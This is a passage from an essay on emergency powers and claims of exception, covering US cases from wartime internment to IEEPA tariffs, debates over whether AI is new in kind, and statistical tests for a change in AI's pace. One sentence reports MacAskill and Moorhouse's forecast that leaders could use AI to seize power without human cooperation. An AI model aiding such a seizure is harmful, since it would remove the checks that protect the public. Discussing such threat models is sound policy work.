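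Secretary of State Colin Powell objected to the memo within a day, warning that following it would reverse more than a century of American policy and weaken protection for American troops. In February 2002, Bush decided that Common Article 3 of the Geneva Conventions did not protect al-Qaeda prisoners. The public could not debate the memo because it stayed secret until the press obtained it in 2004.

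The memo's argument for urgency was that interrogators had to get information quickly to prevent further attacks. In 2014, the Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that the coercive methods in the CIA's interrogation programme were not an effective way to obtain intelligence. It also found that at least 26 of the 119 known detainees had not met the government's own standard for detention. The CIA and the committee's Republican minority disputed the finding on effectiveness. Nobody can rerun the interrogations with lawful methods, but the officials who wanted the exception had the burden of showing that lawful methods would fail.

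The Supreme Court held in 2006 that Common Article 3 did apply, and Congress restricted interrogation methods in 2005 and again in 2015. The national emergency that Bush declared three days after the attacks has lasted much longer. The Brennan Center for Justice's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) records its renewal in August 2025.

### The Federal Reserve in 2008

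The danger in the 2008 financial crisis was real, and fast action helped. Since 1932 the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, had been able to lend beyond the banking system in "unusual and exigent circumstances" if five members of its board agreed. It made 123 small loans to businesses by 1936 and did not use the power again until 2008.

The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on September 15, 2008. The next day a large money market fund, which savers treat almost like a bank account, announced that its one-dollar shares were worth 97 cents. Investors pulled hundreds of billions of dollars out of similar funds. Within days the Fed offered to finance purchases of certain short-term debts from the funds, so that they could pay their investors without selling assets at steep discounts. Duygan-Bump and colleagues (2013), in *How Effective Were the Federal Reserve Emergency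 Liquidity Facilities?*, compared funds that held more of these debts with funds that held less, and concluded that the programme slowed the withdrawals. Several of the researchers worked for the Fed, but their comparison of funds going through the same panic is stronger evidence than the recovery of the markets as a whole.

Outsiders could check much of the claim of a financial emergency in 2008 as events unfolded, because thousands of investors could see prices and withdrawals change daily. The Fed's judgments about particular firms were harder to check. The Fed let Lehman fail and a day later agreed to lend up to $85 billion to the insurer AIG. Fed officials have said that Lehman lacked the collateral for a loan, which the economist Laurence Ball disputes. The Fed also kept the names of most borrowers secret until a 2010 law forced it to publish them.

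Congress would probably have been too slow. The House of Representatives voted down the first version of a separate bank rescue on September 29, two weeks after Lehman's failure. The Fed also had trained staff, good data and the money to lend, so Posner and Vermeule's argument from competence fits this case well.

The Federal Reserve's emergency loans peaked at more than $1 trillion in late 2008, according to a GAO audit. Most of the programmes closed by early 2010, and the borrowers repaid with interest. Congress narrowed the Fed's emergency lending power in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The Fed must now lend through programmes open to a broad group, get the Treasury Secretary's approval, refuse insolvent borrowers and report to Congress within seven days. It used the narrower power in 2020 and 2023, so the limits did not stop it from acting quickly. They might have stopped the AIG loan, which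 went to a single company, and some economists think blocking such loans could make the next crisis worse.

### Export controls on encryption

In the early 1990s, American law classed strong encryption software as a munition. Exporting it required a State Department licence, and officials could treat posting the code on the internet as an export. They argued that widespread encryption would stop intelligence agencies and the police from reading the messages of enemies and criminals.

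Encryption, once used mainly by governments, really was spreading to anyone with a computer. Officials often said they could not explain the danger without revealing secrets. The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, examined this claim in 1996 with a committee of 16, 13 of whom received classified briefings. The committee concluded that the public could reasonably debate encryption policy without classified information.

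The case that the United States needed export controls on encryption was weak, because foreign companies sold encryption too. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries. The controls may have slowed the adoption of strong encryption abroad, since popular American software reached foreign customers with weaker encryption, but a determined enemy could buy elsewhere.

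Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper describing it. Officials told him he needed a licence, and he sued in 1995. The case went to Judge Patel, who had cleared Korematsu twelve years earlier. She ruled that source code is speech and that the licensing system violated the First Amendment. In 1999 an appeals panel agreed by two votes to one, objecting that the rules gave officials "boundless discretion" and had too few procedural safeguards. The court withdrew that opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules in January 2000, before the rehearing. The case ended in 2003 without a final ruling on the constitutional question.

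Some much lighter controls on encryption remain. The old controls also left a security flaw. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could make many websites fall back on the weak "export-grade" encryption of the 1990s, which programmers had never removed.

President Clinton moved most encryption controls to the Commerce Department in 1996. At the time, the department's whole system of export controls rested on a declared national emergency.

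### Emergencies without an end

A Senate committee formed in 1973 found four outdated emergencies still in effect. Becky Little, writing for the History Channel, lists them as the banking emergency Roosevelt declared in 1933, one emergency declared by Truman and two declared by Nixon. The committee also identified about 470 provisions that gave the executive extraordinary powers in an emergency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* (2021).

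Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. The Act requires the president to formally declare an emergency, name the statutes he will use, and renew the declaration every year or let it lapse. A year later Congress passed the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the president block or regulate foreign transactions to deal with an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad.

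The 1976 Act originally let the two houses of Congress end an emergency without the president's agreement. The Supreme Court struck down this kind of legislative veto in 1983, and Congress replaced it with a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Ending an emergency against the president's wishes therefore takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. Ackerman's proposal is nearly the reverse, since it requires rising majorities to keep an emergency going.

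*The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (Casey, Rennack and Elsea, 2024), a Congressional Research Service report updated in September 2025, counts 77 emergencies declared under the act (IEEPA), 46 of which were still in force. President Carter declared the first in 1979 over the hostages in Iran, and it remains in force. These figures leave out emergencies that rely on other statutes, but those are few. Casey and Wilhelm (2022) found that 37 of the 40 emergencies then in force used IEEPA. The Brennan Center's broader list had reached 91 declarations by June 2026.

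Casey and colleagues report that some experts consider the yearly renewals a formality, and until 2023 Congress had never tried to end an IEEPA emergency. The Brennan Center for Justice notes that a separate emergency over Iran, declared in 1995, technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal notice came late. The government then renewed it as if it had never lapsed.

Most IEEPA emergencies support sanctions on particular countries or groups, and Congress has often told presidents to use the statute for this purpose. Thirty-one of the 77 have ended, and the other 46 do not show that the United States has suspended ordinary government 46 times. Declaring an emergency has become a legal way to obtain sanctions powers, so a declaration is now poor evidence that anything unusual has happened.

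Export controls are the clearest example. The statute behind them lapsed in August 2001, as it had several times before, and President Bush declared an emergency to keep the rules in force. Presidents renewed the emergency every year until a permanent replacement for the statute became law on August 13, 2018, according to Hogan Lovells' *Congress mandates permanent statutory basis for U.S. export control regime* (2018). Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* describes the old statute as "defunct" for most of two decades.

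Export controls probably did need to continue, and time was short in August 2001. By the second or third renewal, lack of time had stopped being a good reason to use emergency powers, because the threat was no longer a surprise and Congress was sitting and could have passed a law. The emergency powers may even have delayed legislation by removing the pressure to pass it. Seven years after the new statute passed, the government was still renewing the 2001 emergency, partly because some weapons-related controls continue to rely on it.

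Presidents have also begun to use emergency powers for larger policies. *Trump far outpaces predecessors in calling national emergencies* (Yourish and Smart) counts nine national emergencies in the first seven months of President Trump's second term. He used them to justify hundreds of actions that would usually need a vote in Congress or a long regulatory review. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) cites Justice Jackson's 1952 warning that "emergency powers would tend to kindle emergencies".

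The most expensive of these actions were tariffs. In 2025 Trump declared emergencies over illegal drugs and over "large and persistent" trade deficits, and became the first president to impose tariffs under IEEPA. The rate on most Chinese goods reached 145% at one point. The government itself described the deficits as long-standing, which makes them an odd basis for declaring an emergency.

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six justices held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorise tariffs. They reasoned that the power to "regulate" imports does not include the power to tax them, and that Congress grants tariff powers explicitly and with limits. Three of the six added that even an emergency statute must clearly grant a power of such economic importance. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs*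 (2026) explains that this argument does not bind lower courts, because the other three in the majority thought it unnecessary. The justices did not decide whether trade deficits were an emergency. Trump ended the tariffs on the day of the ruling and renewed the trade emergency a month later.

### Emergency powers across countries

The American record cannot show how emergency powers usually work, because nine out of ten national constitutions provide for emergencies and at least 137 countries declared one between 1985 and 2016. In *Emergencies*, the economists Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022) asked whether fewer people die in natural disasters when a country's constitution gives its government more emergency power. They chose natural disasters because governments can invent political threats much more easily.

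Bjørnskov and Voigt's data cover up to 122 countries from 1990 to 2011, in years when disasters affected at least one person in a thousand. They scored each constitution on how easily the government can declare an emergency and on which powers it gains by doing so (dissolving parliament, suspending rights, seizing property and censoring the media). They then compared death tolls, allowing for the number of people affected, income, population, type of government and other differences.

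More people died in disasters where constitutions granted more emergency powers, and the power to suspend rights accounted for most of the link. How easily a government could declare an emergency made no clear difference to deaths overall, but human rights suffered more where declaring one was easy. Bjørnskov and Voigt think the most likely explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power.

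One problem with that explanation is that the link between powers and deaths was about as strong whether or not the government had declared an emergency that year. If using the powers killed people, the harm should be greatest when a declaration had made them available. Bjørnskov and Voigt reply that their estimates for declared emergencies are imprecise, perhaps because some governments use the powers well and others abuse them.

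Bjørnskov and Voigt also treat the link between broader emergency powers and disaster deaths as causal because disasters strike more or less at random. But countries don't adopt their constitutions at random, and those that give their leaders sweeping powers may also have worse hospitals or more bribery among building inspectors. *Corruption Kills* (Cevik and Jalles, 2023) studied 135 countries from 1980 to 2020 and found more disaster deaths where corruption was worse, and Bjørnskov and Voigt did not include corruption among their main controls. They report the same result in *The Effectiveness of Emergency Constitutions after Natural Disasters* (2024), but a repeat by the same researchers does little to rule out this alternative explanation. The original study gives no support to the idea that broader powers save lives, and the possible role of corruption and poor hospitals weakens its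 evidence that they increase deaths. It also covers only powers written into constitutions, whereas most American emergency powers come from statutes.

In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali examined 853 emergency declarations and classed 115 of them, about 13%, as unlawful under the country's own emergency rules. Unlawful declarations were more common after political turmoil than after natural disasters, and in autocracies than in democracies. A lawful declaration can still be a bad one; the Supreme Court, for example, upheld the exclusion of Japanese Americans.

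### Why famous cases mislead

People remember internment because it was a scandal, but few remember the emergency that a governor declares before a storm and ends the following week. If a historian wrote about all 115 unlawful declarations in that dataset but only one in ten of the rest, about 60% of the declarations covered would be unlawful, compared with 13% in the full dataset. Someone who knows only the famous cases will probably be too suspicious of the next claim of an emergency.

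Secrecy has the opposite effect, because it keeps some abuses off any list of cases. The evidence against DeWitt's report took four decades to emerge, and only because a researcher happened to find a copy that the War Department had failed to burn. Successful projects are also more likely to be remembered. The Manhattan Project is famous partly because the bomb worked. The hardest cases to find are those in which officials followed the ordinary rules, acted too late and let people die, because nobody claimed an emergency that historians could examine.

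Counting famous cases is therefore a poor way to estimate how often emergency claims are false. Comparing places within a single case is more reliable because they faced the same danger. Hawaii and California were at war with the same enemy in the same months, yet the US government sent Japanese Americans to camps en masse in California and not in Hawaii.

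## Whether AI is different in kind from what existing rules cover

Officials in 1942 and 2008 could compare their emergencies with earlier wars and bank runs, but people who want exceptions for AI often deny that any such comparison is possible. In *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), an episode of The Ezra Klein Show, Klein asked whether AI is a new species, for which analogies to past technologies "simply don't hold", or something more normal. AI exceptionalism is the view that AI is different enough from other technologies to need its own rules or exemptions. For this view to be right, AI must be new and existing rules must fit it poorly.

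### A century of progress in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research group Forethought argue that AI could soon fit a century of technological change into a decade. An intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Human research effort grows by a few per cent a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the research effort AI could supply grows more than twentyfold a year, because developers keep adding chips and using them more efficiently. Once AI can do most of a researcher's work, total effort starts to grow at closer to the AI rate. Their argument allows for discoveries getting harder as the easy ones run out, which means that progress will grow more slowly than effort.

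If change came ten times faster, legislatures would not speed up to match. The three years between the start of the Manhattan Project and Hiroshima would shrink to less than four months, and a 60-day comment period would cover as much change as 600 days do now. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect several dangers to arrive together, including new weapons and leaders who can use AI to seize power without the cooperation of soldiers and officials.

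The obvious objection is that much research depends on processes that more thinking cannot speed up. A trial that must follow patients for five years cannot finish sooner, however clever the drug's designer is. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that such bottlenecks would slow the explosion but doubt that they would prevent it.

Even if they are right, their argument gives little support to an exception now, because it is a forecast, while the premise of novelty concerns present conditions. They conclude that people should prepare in advance, because some options will close early. Anyone who expects an explosion in five years can use that time to ask a legislature for a law.

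### AI as a holder of power

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that some AI systems have already become "de facto centers of power" and that policymakers should treat them as a fourth kind of social actor, alongside people, states and businesses. It does not claim that AI is conscious or ought to be a legal person. It bases its argument on software that now screens job applicants, decides on loans and selects what people read, often with little human involvement. On this view, AI differs from printing presses and electricity, which made their users more powerful, because it exercises power itself. The paper argues that regulators miss this difference because they keep borrowing categories from older technologies. It finds that a single law, the European Union's AI Act, treats AI as a product, as infrastructure and as an intermediary.

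The fact that something falls into several legal categories is weak evidence that existing rules don't fit it. The paper draws a parallel with cryptocurrency, which American law treats as property for tax purposes, as a commodity, and sometimes as a security. But a horse is property to the tax office, a hazard to other road users, and a patient to a vet, and no one takes this as evidence that existing law is unsuited to horses.

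The systems in these examples also have owners. When a bank uses a model to reject a loan application, American law already requires the bank to give the applicant specific reasons, and the bank cannot pass that duty on to the model. Treating the model as an actor might even help the bank by letting it blame the model.

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues are more convincing about public law, much of which assumes a human official. A court that reviews an agency's rule asks what reasons the agency had for it. If a model summarised the comments and drafted the rule, there may be nobody who can give those reasons. This is a real mismatch between AI and one body of law. They propose a new set of checks and balances to fix it, which would mean more law for AI.

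### Normal in the way electricity was

The best-known case against exceptionalism is *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so a technology can be normal in their sense and still have enormous effects.

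*AI as Normal Technology* separates what a technology can do from how far it has spread. In slides with the same title, Narayanan starts with the invention of a capability, such as a language model. Companies then build products on it, such as a code editor. Some individuals begin making simple apps with the product, and wider adaptation comes only after that. A breakthrough in capability does not make the later stages equally fast. American factories did not get large productivity gains from electricity until roughly forty years after the first power stations, because owners had to redesign their buildings and working methods around it.

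Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that it is too early for laws against the catastrophes that might come from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do most of the intellectual work people do. According to a review on the legal scholarship site Jotwell, they think such laws would address the wrong problems. They argue that someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have foreseen electricity or computers.

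Critics have disputed the word "normal". *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the framework allows for systems that reason almost as generally as people do, which few would call normal. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 essay, suggests that the idea is popular because people want it to be true, and argues that AI's strangeness makes proper governance urgent.

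Narayanan and Kapoor had answered part of this in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), where they wrote that normal does not mean mundane or predictable. They noted that AI companions and "AI psychosis" surprised most observers, while the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not materialised. They also noted that in 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo forecast the technology of the following years very accurately, but its social effects much less accurately. This evidence supports their separation of capability from impact, but it also counts against confident predictions, including theirs, that the impact will be gradual.

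The two sides have since moved closer. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defended the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself recursively, which is the event MacAskill and Moorhouse predict. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, called advanced AI transformative and wrote that institutions need "serious reforms", though they also criticised AI company chiefs who predict that a century's progress will fit into a few years. The remaining dispute is whether slow human organisations would keep holding back the effects of much more capable AI.

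### Capability and spread in late 2026

The capabilities of late 2026 make it hard to regard AI as ordinary software. Any rule that assumes machines cannot do original expert work is now wrong on that point. In November, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million to 76,000 lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

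However, mathematics is close to the best case for rapid progress. A computer can check a proof easily, and a failed attempt injures nobody. A hospital that adopts a diagnostic model has to retrain staff, change its records system and accept liability for mistakes, so the proof is weak evidence of how soon hospitals will change. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026) describes consumers taking up generative AI in "the most normal way imaginable". That is one observer's impression, but it is compatible with the mathematical results because it concerns adoption, which is a different stage.

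The slow spread of AI is reassuring only about effects that depend on wide adoption. Whether AI replaces accountants depends on decisions at thousands of firms, but a break-in at a hospital's network may need only one attacker with a capable model. Organisational delay can make such an attack worse, because the attacker can act while the hospital is still testing and installing repairs. Kapoor and colleagues want to make resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, central to AI policy. That is a sensible response to this danger, but resilience will take time to build.

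Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, rejects the idea of AGI. In *The Myth of AGI* (2025) he attributes it to three mistaken beliefs: that machines can have unlimited general intelligence, that they will develop their own desires, and that superior calculation would give them unlimited physical power. He argues that fear of this imagined machine distracts governments from particular uses of computers, which they could regulate in familiar ways. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi make a related complaint in a May 2026 essay excerpted in beSpacific's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), mocking writers who treat AGI as a philosopher's stone that will dissolve human institutions.

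Mueller's first objection has lost much of its practical force. Models that write software and prove famous theorems are general enough to concern regulators, whatever "general intelligence" means. Regulators also do not have to decide whether machines can have desires, because a system can do serious harm while pursuing a goal that its user gave it. His third objection is much stronger. Even a system that could prove the Riemann hypothesis would need money, equipment and access to other computers to act in the physical world, and the law can regulate the people who provide them.

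### The law of the horse

Lawyers had a similar argument about the internet. In 1996 Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, told a conference on cyberspace law that the subject made no more sense than "the law of the horse". Many court cases involve selling horses, racing them or being kicked by them. A course that collected these cases would be shallow, he argued, and students would do better to learn the general law of contracts, injuries and property and apply it to horses. He added that legislators often make mistakes, especially about fast-changing technology they understand poorly.

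Lawrence Lessig replied in *The Law of the Horse* (1999) with the example of selling pornography to children. A shop assistant can usually see that a customer is a child, but the operator of a 1990s website could not, so the same prohibition protected fewer children online. The prohibition had depended on a feature of the physical world that the internet lacked. Lessig concluded that social norms, prices and the design of a place constrain people alongside the law, and that online the design is mostly software code. When the code removes a constraint, lawmakers may have to replace it.

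In *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (2015), the law professor Ryan Calo defined a technology as exceptional if bringing it into general use requires systematic changes to law or legal institutions, either to preserve the existing balance of values or to replace it where necessary. Calo thought robots might qualify because they can cause physical injury, behave in ways their makers did not foresee, and strike people as partly like persons.

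Calo's test is whether AI fits existing rules, and the fit can be partial. Swindling a pensioner with a cloned voice is fraud, just as it is with a real one. But a human swindler can make perhaps fifty calls a day, and the police have always implicitly relied on that limit. Software that makes fifty thousand overwhelms them, even though the definition of fraud still applies. This is the kind of problem Lessig describes, and a new duty on telephone companies to identify callers might fix it without suspending fraud law.

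Other rules adjust without an amendment. Under US patent law, an inventor cannot patent something that would have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field. As people with ordinary skill start using AI models that suggest solutions, courts can treat more inventions as obvious.

Anyone who claims that AI has broken an existing rule should also show that the rule worked before AI arrived. Fake comments, for example, flooded a public comment period in 2017, years before chatbots could write fluent letters. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the roughly 22 million comments on that year's repeal of net neutrality rules were fake, and that one college student had submitted 7.7 million of them. A model can now write a million different comments, which makes fakes harder to spot and may justify checking who sent them.

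### New rules and exemptions

If a technology passes Calo's test, the law has to change, but the change may add duties or remove them. Congress did both for nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies run reactors only under a federal licence, which most factories don't need. In 1957 the Price-Anderson Act relieved those companies of some ordinary liability by capping what they would owe after a nuclear accident. Congress meant the cap to cover reactors licensed over the following ten years, and has since extended it to 2065. Each measure addressed a particular feature of nuclear accidents, and neither excused the companies from tax or employment law.

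Anyone who argues that existing rules don't fit AI has to show this separately for each rule they want relaxed. If a model can find software flaws faster than anyone can repair them, that is a reason for a rule about releasing such models, but not for relaxing the rules on what its developer may do with customers' medical records.

According to Hashim and colleagues, each of the three December bills would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest and would require approval before any release.

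People who agree that AI will transform civilisation can still want opposite laws. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares manifestos from rival camps. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects a misaligned superintelligence to wipe out humanity and wants governments to halt AI development or regulate it strictly. The investor Marc Andreessen expects technology to solve every material problem and treats regulation as the enemy. The study covers only one text from each camp, so it cannot establish how such beliefs become policy, but it does show that believing that AI is new in kind does not settle which way the law should change.

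### Which systems the word "AI" covers

Predictions about future systems often turn into demands about present ones because "AI" refers to both. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) argue in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* that the term has no single meaning. A speaker may mean a method, a chatbot, a network of data centres or a superintelligence that nobody has built, and may switch between them without noticing. They accuse the heads of AI companies of profiting from this confusion. Warning that AI could end civilisation advertises its power, and the same executives ask for subsidised energy and looser environmental oversight so that they can build it before China does.

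Suppose a company asks to skip an air-quality permit for a data centre's gas turbines because AI will one day cure cancer, but the data centre will spend its first year running an image generator. Few people would waive the permit if the company said this about the image generator instead of "AI". The company could reply that its current products pay for later research, which may be true, but a profitable shoe manufacturer could make the same argument.

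Campaigners make the same error if they cite a future superintelligence as grounds for restricting a present-day translation program. Sceptics make it in reverse if they take a chatbot's silly mistake as proof that no later model could be dangerous.

Luccioni and LaCroix go too far when they say that policy for "AI" must "necessarily" fail if the word names no unified class of technologies. Bicycles and tanks have little in common, but lawmakers regulate vehicles by defining the kinds they care about. The computing threshold in the FRONTIER Act is an imperfect attempt to do that for AI. An executive's warning can also be true despite a commercial motive, and Luccioni and LaCroix acknowledge that some of the field's most revered researchers give similar warnings.

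### The "Super Intelligence" order

The belief that AI is unprecedented has shaped government policy as well as investment, according to an essay from the technology publisher O'Reilly. A recent example is Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, which President Trump signed on September 29, 2026. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes the order's reasoning that today's systems "far exceed what was envisioned" when people first spoke of artificial intelligence and represent a "new era".

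Trump's order tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in their letters, websites and reports. *The government stops saying AI* (Inside the Suits, 2026) quotes a passage stating that, where the order applies, the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump had asked his social media followers to choose between two names, and that 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "Super Intelligence". The order cites no other consultation.

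Trump had declared a new era, but the order changed almost nothing in law. It defines Super Intelligence the way federal law already defines artificial intelligence, as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. An office spam filter probably meets that definition. Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording. The law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) explains that federal law will cover the same range of technologies unless Congress amends it. The order gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until November 28, to propose a new definition for Congress to consider.

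The declaration accompanied a policy. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that on the day of the signing the White House also announced an accord with AI companies, and that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with them over regulating them. A week earlier, according to Wiley, Kratsios had told the United Nations Security Council that governments should avoid new international structures that could constrain innovation. The claim that current systems exceed everything their inventors imagined might as easily have been used to justify a licensing law.

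The new name has also caused some confusion. Giella found both terms on federal websites, and Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Six days before the signing, Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported a proposal to ban "superintelligence" as one type of AI. If Congress passed such a ban using the executive order's definition, it would also outlaw spam filters.

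In early December, Senator Bernie Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and urged Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. A senator cannot declare a national emergency, so Sanders was in effect asking for ordinary legislation. Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would reserve the term "SI" for frontier language models at or near superintelligence. That meaning would be much narrower than the one in Trump's order.

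## How to measure whether the pace of AI has really changed

Outsiders can test the claim that AI now improves faster than it used to. This claim is one version of the novelty premise, and the time premise often depends on it too, since a procedure that kept up with last year's pace may be too slow for this year's. Economists have tested for changes of this kind since 1960, and their methods help explain why two people can look at the same chart of AI progress and disagree about whether the pace has changed.

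### Growth, jumps and breaks

A regime change, which statisticians call a structural break, is a lasting change in the process that produces events, as opposed to one unusual event. For AI, it would mean that the rate of improvement had changed and that later models continued to improve at the new rate.

Very fast growth can continue for years at the same rate. Suppose the length of the longest task that a model can finish doubles every seven months, starting from one hour. It reaches about 3 hours after one year, 11 after two and 35 after three. The third year adds more hours than the first two combined, so it feels like a new era even though the doubling time hasn't changed. Analysts therefore use a logarithmic chart, on which every doubling takes up the same height and steady exponential growth is a straight line.

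| Pattern | On a logarithmic chart | What later models do |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing exponential | One straight line | Stay on the line |
| One-off jump | The line moves up and keeps its slope | Stay the same distance above the old line |
| Regime change | The line becomes steeper | Pull further and further away from the old line |
| Noise | A few models land above the line | Fall back to it |

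A faster pace and a one-off jump can look alike for a long time. If the doubling time fell from seven months to four, models would be about 1.3 doublings above the old trend after a year, just as they would be after a one-off jump of that size. After another year, the gap would be 2.6 doublings if the pace had changed, but still 1.3 if there had only been a jump.

A one-time jump in AI capability can matter as much as a change in the rate of progress. If a new model can break into a hospital's network, the hospital has no reason to care whether progress has sped up. But someone who argues for a standing exception on the ground that the law will fall further behind every year is making a claim about the rate of progress.

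### Testing for a break

The economist Gregory Chow published the standard test for a break at a known date in 1960. The analyst first fits one straight line to all the data and adds up the squared distances between the line and the points, which gives a total S. She then splits the data at the suspected date, fits a separate line to each part, and gets the totals S₁ and S₂. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so she has to work out whether they fit better than chance would explain:

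F = [(S − S₁ − S₂) / k] ÷ [(S₁ + S₂) / (n − 2k)]

Here n is the number of data points and k is the number of coefficients in each line, which is two if the line has a level and a slope. The first bracket is the improvement in fit per extra coefficient, and the second is the scatter that remains after fitting two lines. When k is two, F exceeds about 3.0 only 5% of the time in a long series with no break.

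Suppose an analyst has twenty models, S is 30, and S₁ and S₂ add up to 20. Then F is 5 divided by 1.25, or 4.0. With so few models, the 5% threshold is a little higher, at about 3.6, and her result exceeds it.

That threshold is right only if she chose the date before she saw the data. Most people instead notice a bend in the chart and then test for a break there. An analyst who tried twenty dates would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests were independent. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the true figure is lower, but still well above 5%.

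Richard Quandt, another economist, suggested calculating the test statistic at every plausible date and keeping the largest result. In 1993 Donald Andrews worked out how large that maximum tends to be when there is no break. For two coefficients, and excluding the first and last 15% of the series as possible break dates, the 5% threshold rises from about 3 to about 5.9, so the analyst's 4.0 falls well short.

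Andrews's thresholds assume a long series and variables that do not rise over time. Charts of AI progress have few points, and their variable is time, so a careful analyst would simulate thousands of series without a break and see how large F gets by chance. Excluding the final 15% of the series also makes a break in the last few months almost impossible to test, and claims of a change are usually about those months.

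### A worked example

Suppose a capability used to double every seven months and someone claims that it now doubles every four. The old rate is 1/7, or 0.143 doublings a month, and the claimed new rate is 0.25, a difference of 0.107. Suppose also that the old rate is known exactly, which favours the claimant, and that individual models typically land one doubling above or below the trend line.

The standard error of a slope is the typical amount by which chance moves it. It equals the scatter divided by the square root of a sum, which is found by squaring each model's distance in months from the average date and adding the results. For eight models evenly spaced over 12 months, the sum is about 123 and the standard error is 0.090. The claimed speed-up is therefore only about 1.2 standard errors, while statistical significance usually requires about two. Even if the speed-up is real, the analyst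 has roughly a one-in-five chance of getting a significant result.

Sixteen models over 24 months give a sum of about 870 and a standard error of 0.034, so the same speed-up is about 3.2 standard errors. Doubling both the number of models and the period makes the estimate almost three times as precise, because a slope can be estimated more precisely from models far apart in time than from models close together. The speed-up would just pass the stricter test for a date chosen afterwards, which requires about 2.9 standard errors when only the slope may change.

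A change in pace would be much easier to detect if models scattered less around the trend line. If they typically landed within half a doubling of it, the difference would already be 2.4 standard errors after the first year, with eight models.

### From evidence to a decision

Officials may have to decide before two years of data arrive. Bayes's rule lets them combine the evidence they have with what they believed beforehand. Suppose an official gives the claimed break a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9. If she then sees evidence that is five times as likely if the break is real as if it is not, the odds become 5 to 9, a probability of about 36%.

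In the worked example, reaching a factor of five takes about sixteen months and eleven models, if the measured slope is exactly what the claimant said. Eight models over a year would give a factor of only two and a probability of 18%, while sixteen over two years would give a factor of nearly 150 and a probability of 94%.

An exception is worth making if its benefit when the claim is true, multiplied by the chance that the claim is true, exceeds its harm when the claim is false, multiplied by the chance that the claim is false. If the claim has a 36% chance of being true, the benefit must be more than about 1.8 times the harm. An official can therefore be right to act on a claim that is probably false, if missing a real change would be bad enough.

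Irreversible harm adds to either the benefit or the cost of making an exception, depending on which choice would cause it. If waiting would let someone release a weapon that nobody could recall, preventing that loss is a benefit of acting. If the exception would bankrupt a company or reveal a secret, that loss is a cost. People who ask for exceptions and people who oppose them both tend to count only the irreversible harm that supports their case. When both acting and waiting could cause such harm, irreversibility alone cannot determine whether the exception is justified.

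An exception that is easier to undo can be held to a lower standard. Suppose an order costs $10 million a month if the claim behind it is false. An order that lasts two years would need a benefit of more than $432 million, but one that a review will end after three months would need only $54 million. The shorter order will usually prevent less harm, though not much less if the feared attack is weeks away.

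### Base rates

The 10% in this calculation needs a source. Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff's *This Time Is Different* (2009) is the best-known warning against claims of novelty. It draws on records of financial crises from 66 countries over eight centuries, including at least 250 defaults on foreign debt since 1800. In boom after boom, investors and officials had said that the old rules of valuation no longer applied.

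This is a good reason to start with a low probability, but it doesn't establish how low. Reinhart and Rogoff started with crises and looked back at what people had believed. To find out how often "this time is different" is false, someone would also have to count the times people said it and were right, as many were about railways and computers. Investors in a boom said that a familiar danger had gone away, which is closer to a company's argument that old safety checks are obsolete than to a warning about a new danger.

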